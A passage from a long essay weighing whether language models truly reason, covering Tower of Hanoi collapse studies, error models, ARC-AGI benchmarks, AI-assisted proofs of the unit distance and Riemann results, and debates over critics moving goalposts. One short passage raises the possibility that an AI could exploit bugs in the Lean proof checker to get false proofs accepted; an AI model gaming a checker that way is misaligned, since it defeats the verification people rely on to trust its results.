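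Kambhampati's group was right about the standard models it tested, but the prediction that models would fail on disguised problems has proved wrong for the best reasoning models. Developers may have trained these models on many planning problems with arbitrary names. Even so, a model that learned to plan from such practice, and can now plan with names it has never seen, has the ability that the disguise was meant to detect.

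### Ten discs and 1,023 moves

Disguising a problem doesn't change the number of steps needed to solve it. To vary that number, a group at Apple, including several people who had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, used puzzles that can be made larger without adding rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which discs of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

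The shortest way to move *n* discs is to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1, which works out to 2^*n* − 1. Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The rule stays the same throughout, so anyone who knows it can solve a larger puzzle by applying it carefully for more moves.

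In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues asked reasoning models to write out every move in a solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and fell to about zero beyond that. Three other puzzles showed a similar pattern. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

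Shojaee and colleagues also found that, close to the point of collapse, models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, even with plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made almost no difference. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. In that puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. The contrast between the two puzzles is their best evidence for mimicry, because difficulty seemed to depend more on familiarity than on length.

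Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of his complaints was that the longest solutions did not fit in the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for twelve discs takes some 41,000 tokens, which fits, but one for thirteen takes about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than twelve discs. But a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues that models choose to stop early, and cites one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

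A model that stopped only to save space would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made illegal or wrong moves early, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight discs. Two later experiments support them. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the models never cut their answers short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at about eight discs. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but not the collapse in accuracy that begins on smaller ones.

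Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen discs, and nearly all the programs worked, though he ran few trials. But this program is a standard textbook exercise, so a system that only recited text would also do well. The result shows that the models had the procedure in some form, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't carry it out step by step.

His other complaint was correct. Six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a three-person boat, and the original study had counted every failure on those puzzles against the models. The revised version omits them and cites the collapse at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the two-person boat, the version Claude had failed at three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably took a hundred pairs across. Its worst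 results were with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. So the claim that models can't solve even short river crossings did not hold for another model, and the length of the solution was a poor guide to difficulty.

### Whether a sudden collapse shows mimicry

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the Apple study to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They specified that accuracy should decline gradually as problems grow if a model truly reasons, and drop abruptly if it matches patterns. They found abrupt drops, often of more than 50%, and concluded that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, had found similar drops in logic problems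 and in finding connections through networks.

That criterion is clear but probably bad. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a solver with a small, constant error rate will seem to fail suddenly as discs are added. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% and twelve discs 2%, using the same method throughout. Utsho and colleagues give the formula for these success rates and note that it leads to a sharp collapse.

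Independent slips can't be the whole explanation, though. By this formula, a solver that completes five discs 95% of the time should still complete eight about 66% of the time, and the models Apple tested did far worse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent slips fit the data badly. They propose that the errors are connected through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses at each step to pick out the earlier tokens that matter. In their account, if the model gives slightly too much weight to the wrong tokens, small errors add up over a long text of similar tokens, and once the total passes a threshold the model writes a wrong token.

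From this they derive a formula for accuracy *a* on a task of length *c*:

*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) ÷ Γ(*q*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version, *r* is a rate of noise, and *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. If *q* is 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). The table compares the two accounts, with both set to give 95% at five discs:

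| Discs | Moves | Independent slips | Connected errors (*q* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

The last column looks much more like the Apple results, and its results don't depend on the models lacking a method. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including multiplication and another task from *Faith and Fate*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the discs at random to rule out a memorised solution and told the models exactly how to find each move. Accuracy still collapsed, following the formula's curve.

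The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fitted again when the researchers made the model follow one fixed procedure, so they suspect that Gemini had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. That would support Dziri, since someone who had fully learned addition wouldn't need to switch methods. Other mechanisms could also produce a similar curve, so a good fit doesn't prove the explanation. The Apple group might add that failing to follow explicit instructions is itself a failure of reasoning, but that would be a failure of concentration, which tells us little about whether the model is copying.

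*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives further evidence that the models can manage the individual steps. It describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by dividing the work among many separate calls to language models. The surrounding software did the dividing, so the result is an achievement of the whole system rather than of the models alone. In Corrêa's tests, GPT-5 also produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps by itself, so there can't be a general limit at a hundred or so steps.

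Sudden drops on long problems are therefore real, and researchers were still finding them in 2026. They count against the claim that reasoning models carry out procedures reliably. They are much weaker evidence for mimicry, because a solver that follows the right procedure but makes occasional random errors would fail in the same way. A better test would be to examine where the mistakes occur. A model that matches fragments should go wrong where the next step is unusual, while one that loses its place should do so almost anywhere, and more often as the text gets longer.

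### Small models with known training data

Outsiders don't know what a company's large model saw in training, so they can't be certain that a problem is new to it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, where they controlled every example. They could then vary the task, the length of the reasoning, or the format of the question, one at a time. They hypothesized that written reasoning imitates the reasoning in the training data, and so works only as far as a new question resembles that data. The models' written reasoning, which they called a "brittle mirage", did well on familiar kinds of problem and broke down as the problems became less like them.

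This is a very clean test for the small models, because the hypothesis would have been wrong if they had coped with large shifts. The implications for large models are much less clear, since they differ in more than size. Training on only a few artificial tasks does little to favour a general rule over a narrow one that fits the examples equally well. Large models train on varied data, which rule out many of the narrow rules. Developers also reward large reasoning models for correct answers, which can reinforce methods that don't appear in any human-written example.

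Dziri's experiment with GPT-3 gives the extrapolation some support, since GPT-3 is a large model and also failed on problems just outside the sizes it was trained on. But GPT-3 had learned from written solutions, without rewards for its own attempts. In another controlled study, *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) used over 23 million logical statements and their proofs, training models on short proofs and testing them on longer ones. Models that wrote out their reasoning did well on broad, shallow problems, which have many branches but few steps in each. On narrow, deep problems they did worse than models that answered directly. "Brittle" is too simple a description, since how far reasoning extends beyond the training data seems to depend on the shape of the problem.

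Applying Zhao's hypothesis to a commercial model raises a larger difficulty. People can explain any failure by saying the problem was too far from the training data, and any success by saying it was close enough. No result could count against the hypothesis unless critics define a separate measure of distance before testing the model. Corrêa's random names are one attempt at a large shift, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of the 245 problems it had solved. Someone could repeat Zhao's experiment with steadily larger models and more varied training tasks. If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems stayed the same, that would justify extending the finding to large models. If it shrank, the finding would apply mostly to small ones.

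### Learning something new

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it needs. He argued that skill at a task is little evidence of intelligence by itself, because developers can produce such skill with enough training data. A program that has played millions of chess games may be excellent at chess but unable to learn draughts. A system that only reuses stored patterns should therefore do badly at any task its training did not prepare it for.

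His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, has released two more editions:

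| Edition | Launch | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles | 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | under 20% | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | March 2026 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |

The figure of under 20% comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey that was already out of date on the best systems when it appeared in March 2026.

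In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the AI's number, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. A very low score can therefore come from a system that finishes levels but uses many more actions than a person, as well as from one that doesn't finish them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

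ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the different testing conditions behind GPT-6 Astra's two scores. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The second condition is arguably the fairer comparison with human players, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should manage with only its notes.

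Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The organisation reported that it had not anticipated this result. This is one of the few predictions in this section where the same people specified a result, ran the test and recorded that they had been wrong.

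The result is strong evidence against the idea that Astra can only repeat solutions it has seen. It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his definition also takes into account the experience that went into training. The action counts start when the game begins, so they leave out any earlier practice, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. Testing Astra on a new kind of game would help to check this, because the score should fall sharply if practice explains it.

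That is one legitimate reason to keep making new editions, though it can look like moving the goalposts. The dates mostly support ARC Prize. Its 2024 technical report discussed a second edition two weeks before o3's breakthrough, and ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and the claim that people find the puzzles easy. ARC Prize previewed the third edition in July 2025, well before any system did well on the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described it in advance as the first major change of format since 2019. So both editions were planned as harder tests, but the third also widened the criterion by testing the ability to explore a game and guess its goal, which the grids never measured.

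ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system had general intelligence, so it isn't going back on a promise now. But it has not set a score on any edition so far that would settle the question. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person, so there could always be another task to test. Bender and Koller's "sufficiently sensitive test" had the same weakness, but ARC Prize has to build each test and show that ordinary people can pass it.

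The fourth edition may not keep that condition. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one. Presumably, most of the 500 people who played the games for ARC-AGI-3 could do neither on request. If the next test requires abilities most people lack, it will be a new criterion, and a low score will no longer show that AI is missing something ordinary people have.

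## The counter-charge against claims of reasoning, and the test of new mathematics

Popper's standard also applies to claims that language models reason. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that these claims don't meet it. Mossel, a mathematician, wrote the paper in January 2026, before the year's most striking results. He was responding to reports that models had shown some general intelligence, contributed to science or produced new mathematics.

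Mossel points out that when a company announces that its model has discovered a theorem, outsiders can't search the training data for it. Even if they could, the theorem might be there in different words or another language. They often can't repeat the experiment, because companies keep updating their models. They rarely see the whole exchange between the model and the scientists, so they can't tell who had the key idea. They also don't hear about the failed attempts or learn what the same scientists would have achieved without AI.

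He therefore wants researchers to publish four things: the training algorithm *T*, the training data *D* with a tool for searching them, the trained model *A*, and *P*, the full transcript of the prompts and replies. Anyone who claims that AI made a team more efficient should also list who worked on the project, how much effort each person put in and what resources they had.

Among the studies of mimicry, those on small or open models come closest to meeting Mossel's four requirements. Zhao and colleagues trained their own models on data they controlled, and Merrill, Smith and Elazar could compare Pythia's output with its training text. The best-known results about commercial models, including the failures, don't meet all four, so Mossel's rules would also exclude a good deal of the critics' evidence. GPT-4, which misread the ciphers, and Claude, which made errors in the Tower of Hanoi, are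 both closed models. If closed data make it hard to show that a success was new, they also make it hard to show that a model failed because a problem was unlike its training data.

The rules are also stricter than Popper's. The claim "This model found a proof that nobody had published" rules out an earlier publication containing the proof. Anyone who finds one has refuted the claim, even without access to the training data. Fencing off a lake makes it harder to look for black swans there, but "all swans are white" is as falsifiable as before. Mossel's argument works better as a complaint about credit. Without transcripts and a count of failures, outsiders can't tell how much of a discovery to attribute to the model, which is a serious problem for the two most impressive cases of 2026.

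### Two open problems

The first case is the geometry problem of finding how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. The mathematician Paul Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it from doing so.

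On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) states the result that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are ever larger arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + ε) pairs. The model used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory developed for other purposes. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and explained it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). One of them, Noga Alon, thinks it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Another, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), which reports his verdict, adds that the model was general-purpose.

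The second case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with the company's model Claude. There was no paper, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and held back a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Lean has a small core that tests every step against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to read a proof to know whether it is valid, though people must still check that the final statement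 means what it should. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

### What copying can explain

A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. Experts might have overlooked an existing proof, which is a real risk with obscure problems but very unlikely with these two. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a distinct approach that is far from ready by Masullo's own account. In the unit distance case, a system that repeated the prevailing view would have wrongly agreed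 with Erdős. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts largely agreed with him and had put more effort into proving his conjecture than into disproving it.

Even when a proof is new, a model can still have copied its parts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses a spectrum described by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the whole solution is already in the training data. Towards the other, the model applies or combines known techniques, as most human mathematicians do, and this can amount to genuine research. According to a column published by the Mathematical Association of America, the model behind the unit distance result assumed that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. The columnist adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

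These proofs clearly contradict the version of the mimicry objection in which a model reassembles long stored passages, though GPT-2 had already refuted that version by producing new text. They are also very hard to reconcile with the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that surface patterns explain everything a model does. Its defenders would have to say that whatever led a model from points on a plane to class field towers was a surface pattern.

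Other versions of the objection are easier to reconcile with these results. Dziri and colleagues expected models to fail on calculations much larger than those in their training data, and the Riemann proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. But their hypothesis was about a model working alone, and this model worked with a proof checker and a mathematician. Zhao and colleagues held that written reasoning breaks down far from the training data, but nobody had measured beforehand how far from it these problems were. Floridi and colleagues proposed testing models on puzzles with a twist unlike any training example. An open problem surely qualifies, but they were writing about inferring causes from effects, and a proof is a deduction. Bender's description is compatible with both results, because she can call any new proof a remix.

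### Guesses and a proof checker

Defenders of the mimicry objection have one good explanation left for new mathematics from a model. The model might generate huge numbers of plausible arguments by imitating mathematical writing, while a checker rejects the bad ones. The surviving arguments would be new and correct, even though the model had only been guessing.

As with long calculations, if each of 1,000 steps is independently right with probability *r*, the whole argument is right with probability *r*^1000. If *r* is 0.99, this is about 0.000043, or one success in about 23,000 tries, which a large company could afford. If *r* is 0.9, it is one success in about 6 × 10^45 tries, which is effectively never. A machine making a billion tries a second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10^26.

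This explanation therefore works only if the guesser is very good, and a critic has to explain where the 99% comes from. The model can't have copied the whole argument, but a new argument may consist mostly of familiar kinds of steps, each of which the model may have seen many times in other proofs.

Lean makes guessing much cheaper, because it can test each step as soon as the model writes it. The model then has to redo only the step that failed, and on average it writes 1,000 ÷ *r* steps in total:

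| Chance that a step is right | Full attempts needed if the check comes at the end | Steps written if Lean checks each one |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 3 | 1,001 |
| 99% | about 23,000 | 1,010 |
| 90% | about 6 × 10^45 | 1,111 |
| 50% | about 10^301 | 2,000 |

If Lean checks every step, even a model that gets half of them wrong finishes quickly. But Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, not that it leads toward a proof. Suppose the proof also involves 20 choices of direction, and each wrong choice leads to a dead end that Lean can't detect. A model that chooses correctly 90% of the time will need about eight tries to get all 20 right. At 50% it will need about a million, and at 10% about 10^20. So a proof checker can make up for unreliable steps, but a person or the model still has to choose the direction well.

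Guess-and-check is a less natural explanation of the unit distance result, because people verified that proof. Experts can't read 23,000 long proofs, so either bad ones were fairly rare or OpenAI had models sort them first. Outsiders don't know which. The newsletter Natural 20 notes that OpenAI did not disclose the prompts, the number of attempts, or the computing cost. OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's reasoning, which Smithsonian Magazine describes as a "rewritten summary". By Mossel's standard, the result lacks all four items.

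### What records of attempts show

To tell whether a model is only guessing or is learning from its failures, researchers would need better records: a log of every attempt, where each one failed, and everything the people involved told the model. If the model is only guessing, an attempt made after a hundred failures has the same chance of success as the first, and the number of tries needed rises steeply with the length of the proof. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the proof is checked only at the end, a 1,000-step proof takes about 23,000 tries on average, and a 2,000-step proof takes about 537 million. If the model learns from its failures, later attempts should do better than earlier ones, and the number of tries should rise less steeply with length.

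The most detailed account available is of an earlier result. In August 2026, Claude proved that at least two thirds of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous best of 5/12. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* covers 60 agents, separate instances of Claude launched by a coordinating instance. Two supplied the core ideas and thirteen checked claims. Another thirty were meant to make progress on the full hypothesis, but two never ran and the others' work failed or went unused. An earlier session with about 1,000 agents had also failed, and the proof used nothing from it.

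Counting every agent from both sessions gives two core contributions in about 1,060 launches, a far higher rate than one in 23,000. The comparison is rough, because an agent could work for hours and discard many ideas. How Claude used its failures is more informative. One agent tried to construct an object that would have proved the whole hypothesis, but found negative values where it needed positive ones. Twelve hours later, the coordinator suggested using those negative values to limit the number of zeros off the line. A second agent showed that this would give no limit, but that counting the positive values instead would prove that at least half the zeros are on the line.

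A third agent raised the figure to two thirds by adapting a step from a 1973 paper by Hugh Montgomery. For any whole number *m*, (*m* − 1)² cannot be negative, so *m*² ≥ 2*m* − 1. The agent proved a similar inequality for matrices, so Montgomery's argument no longer needed to assume the Riemann hypothesis. The agent's instructions had described his step but recommended a different approach. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), which names the model as its author, credits earlier mathematicians with every analytic ingredient. But blind guessing does not explain why one agent's failed attempt became the next agent's starting point.

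This record has weaknesses. Claude wrote it from the logs without human editing and sorted the attempts afterwards. Anthropic chose which case to publish. The model was unreleased, although readers can ask the people named in the paper for the full session transcript.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides some independent evidence by rerunning the unit distance problem on Gemini 3.1 Pro with internet access switched off. Over 15 rounds, its software passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft used the same central construction as OpenAI's proof. If Gemini's training ended before May, it can't have read that proof, although the researchers already knew that a counterexample existed.

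Companies announce their successes, so nobody knows how many problems their models tried. Adamczewski and Bloom call such results "a numerator without a denominator". They chose a fixed list of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. These results may understate what the systems can do, since the list leaves out problems that AI had already solved. Repeating the test with budgets of $30 and $3,000 per problem would show how much success depends on the number of attempts.

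Selective reporting is less of a worry with the Riemann hypothesis, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz. With earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance. That still doesn't show how many attempts the result took, and Alpöge has published a timeline but not a transcript.

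### Who did the work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Some readers took the title literally and accused him of belittling the models, so he added a note laughing at them for missing the irony. The joke works only against people who used "stochastic parrots" to predict that language models could not produce such a result.

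Aaronson expected people to question whether the proof would stand. He warned that bugs in Lean had once allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs. He still bet on the proof, because nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers that cannot accept a false proof, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

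The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were misreading it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work throughout. He also points to Lean and its library Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics and has no equivalent in fields such as medicine. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he describes as brute force that did not generalise to much else.

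Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, partly supports Marcus. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right version of the problem. The August attempt is further evidence. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis in that attempt. The human in that session mostly sent one-line prompts such as "Push it to 2/3". Claude succeeded three months later with an expert's help. The models may also have improved in between, and Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI result from October.

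But Alpöge also writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof needed a substitute for a technique that does not carry over to whole numbers, and he credits Claude with the decisive idea, a long chain of mathematical constructions known as theta lifts. He admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so he can't have dictated them. His guidance explains how the search got its direction, which is where a checker helps least, but not how Claude filled in the rest.

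Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue would be stronger if he said how many attempts Claude made. "Brute force" would be fair if there were millions for each one that worked. His point about specialised tools fits the unit distance result less well, since a general-purpose model produced it and people checked it. He has good reason to doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to fields where answers are harder to verify. That doubt is about how widely the ability extends, since a model could reason well in mathematics and badly in business.

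### Whether a proof must be understood

Some responses question whether the Riemann result is a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows a proof does not have to trust anyone else to believe the theorem. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet follow the Riemann proof.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related complaint, that no human can claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it. The association also said that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. Checks completed over the following days largely resolved the doubt about correctness, but they did not address the complaint about understanding and responsibility.

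This could look like the white-swan manoeuvre. A machine proves the most famous open theorem in mathematics, and critics reply that a real proof has to be understood by people. The magazine encourages this reading when it announces a "radical new definition" of proof in its introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's article. But the article relies mainly on history, which supports it, because the demand for understanding is older than the machines that now fail to meet it. The mathematician William Thurston, who died in 2012, said, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis (2026) opened *The fall of the theorem economy* with that line in April, a month before the unit distance result.

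But Thurston's remark is about what mathematics is for, so someone can agree with him and still call the Lean file a proof, though a disappointing one. De Toffoli and Duede go further by making understanding part of what a proof needs to serve its purpose, which conflicts with an equally old view of proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof about a century ago as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians accepted this definition in principle, he writes, but as far as he knows nobody ever submitted a paper that strictly followed it. They could accept both standards because, for most of the time since, a person who had a valid proof usually understood it too.

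De Toffoli and Duede are choosing between two existing standards, which is more defensible than inventing one. They acknowledge that many people treat formal proof as the ideal, and they openly suggest that mathematicians may now want a new ideal. They would need to apply their standard consistently. Appel and Haken's 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check a large number of cases. If nobody can follow all of those cases by hand, that proof has a similar defect, although people understand its overall plan.

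De Toffoli and Duede's argument does little to support the mimicry objection, because it concerns what people gain from a proof, and a model could reason its way to a proof that nobody else can follow. The unit distance result also shows that an AI proof can meet their standard. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who studied it, soon used the same approach to find a better arrangement. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues then used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof substantially. If they do, and mathematicians come to understand it, De Toffoli and Duede's objection to the proof will no longer apply.

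## Whether the same critics moved the line

The historical part of the charge is that whenever a model does what the critics said it couldn't, they find something else it can't do. To show this about a particular critic, we need a text in which that critic sets a criterion and a later one in which the critic replaces it after a model has met it. A dated list of objections by different people doesn't show this, because each person may have held the same view throughout.

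In *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander accused Gary Marcus of moving the line. He described a cycle in which a new AI does something amazing, and then someone, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. A bigger model then manages the tasks, and the objectors look for slightly harder ones.

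### Fifteen failed prompts

Alexander took his evidence from two essays. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which The Gradient published in January 2020, Marcus gave GPT-2 the openings of very simple stories. In one, two trophies were on a table and another was added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August, Marcus and Davis reported similar failures by GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). Given a story about someone who stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

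Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that an earlier GPT-3 had failed. By his own scoring, it got between five and seven of the nine right, and four and a half of the six. He also tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples by hand.

Some of the improvement could be luck. Marcus had selected prompts that GPT-2 failed, and GPT-2's answers varied a lot between trials, so it might have passed a few on a second try. It had scored about 20.6% on his pilot benchmark. At that rate, it would get about two of the nine prompts right on a rerun, and five or more only about 2% of the time. The improvement was probably real, though the test was tiny.

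It is less clear that Marcus drew a line at these tasks. He doesn't claim in either essay that larger models will never be able to count trophies. He presents the failures as symptoms of a general lack of understanding. He and Davis expected people to reword the prompts until GPT-3 succeeded, and they answered that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. Their standard was reliability. They also reused at least one question that Marcus had already put to GPT-2, about clothes left at a dry cleaner's.

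Alexander accepted that Marcus might still be right. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, greets you again if you say hello an hour into a conversation, and fixing that would not make it intelligent. But if each new model fixes the failures a critic points to, the critic has less evidence of an underlying flaw. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander argued that it is odd to conclude that no such system will ever match the brain because one far smaller than the brain reasoned badly, when a larger one reasoned noticeably better.

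### Pinker's defence of new tests

In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had portrayed him as a lone crusader. One of the others was the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker, who defended the search for new failures in an exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

Pinker separated two questions: whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does, and whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI. On the first question, he treated the failures as tests of a hypothesis, and said it makes no sense for a science to settle permanently on one benchmark. As further evidence, he pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, which he put at roughly 10,000 years of non-stop talking, while a child learns to speak quite well in about three years.

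This is a good defence of Pinker's own claim, which is about people, but it supports the mimicry objection less well. As Pinker says, aeroplanes can match or outdo birds while working differently, so a model could reason well and still be a poor theory of the human mind.

He admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. He doubted that its successors would avoid the blunders, but said in advance that if they did, this would not show that human language works like GPT. He was less careful about the evidence from how people used GPT-3. He wrote that GPT-3 extrapolates text while people use language to express intentions, and that this is why "no one is using GPT-3 to answer their email" or write legal briefs. People now use chatbots for both. If the absence of these uses supported his account in 2022, their spread should count against it.

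Aaronson remarked that both sides agreed that GPT-3 was astonishing and that it was just a text predictor, and differed only in which fact they emphasized. He expected to know much more by the end of the decade, including whether such models could produce original mathematical proofs. Four years before the results of 2026, then, he had already named proofs as a sign to watch for.

### The versions in order

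The table lists some of the main versions since 2020.

| Version | What it ruled out | What happened | What the same people said next |
|---|---|---|---|
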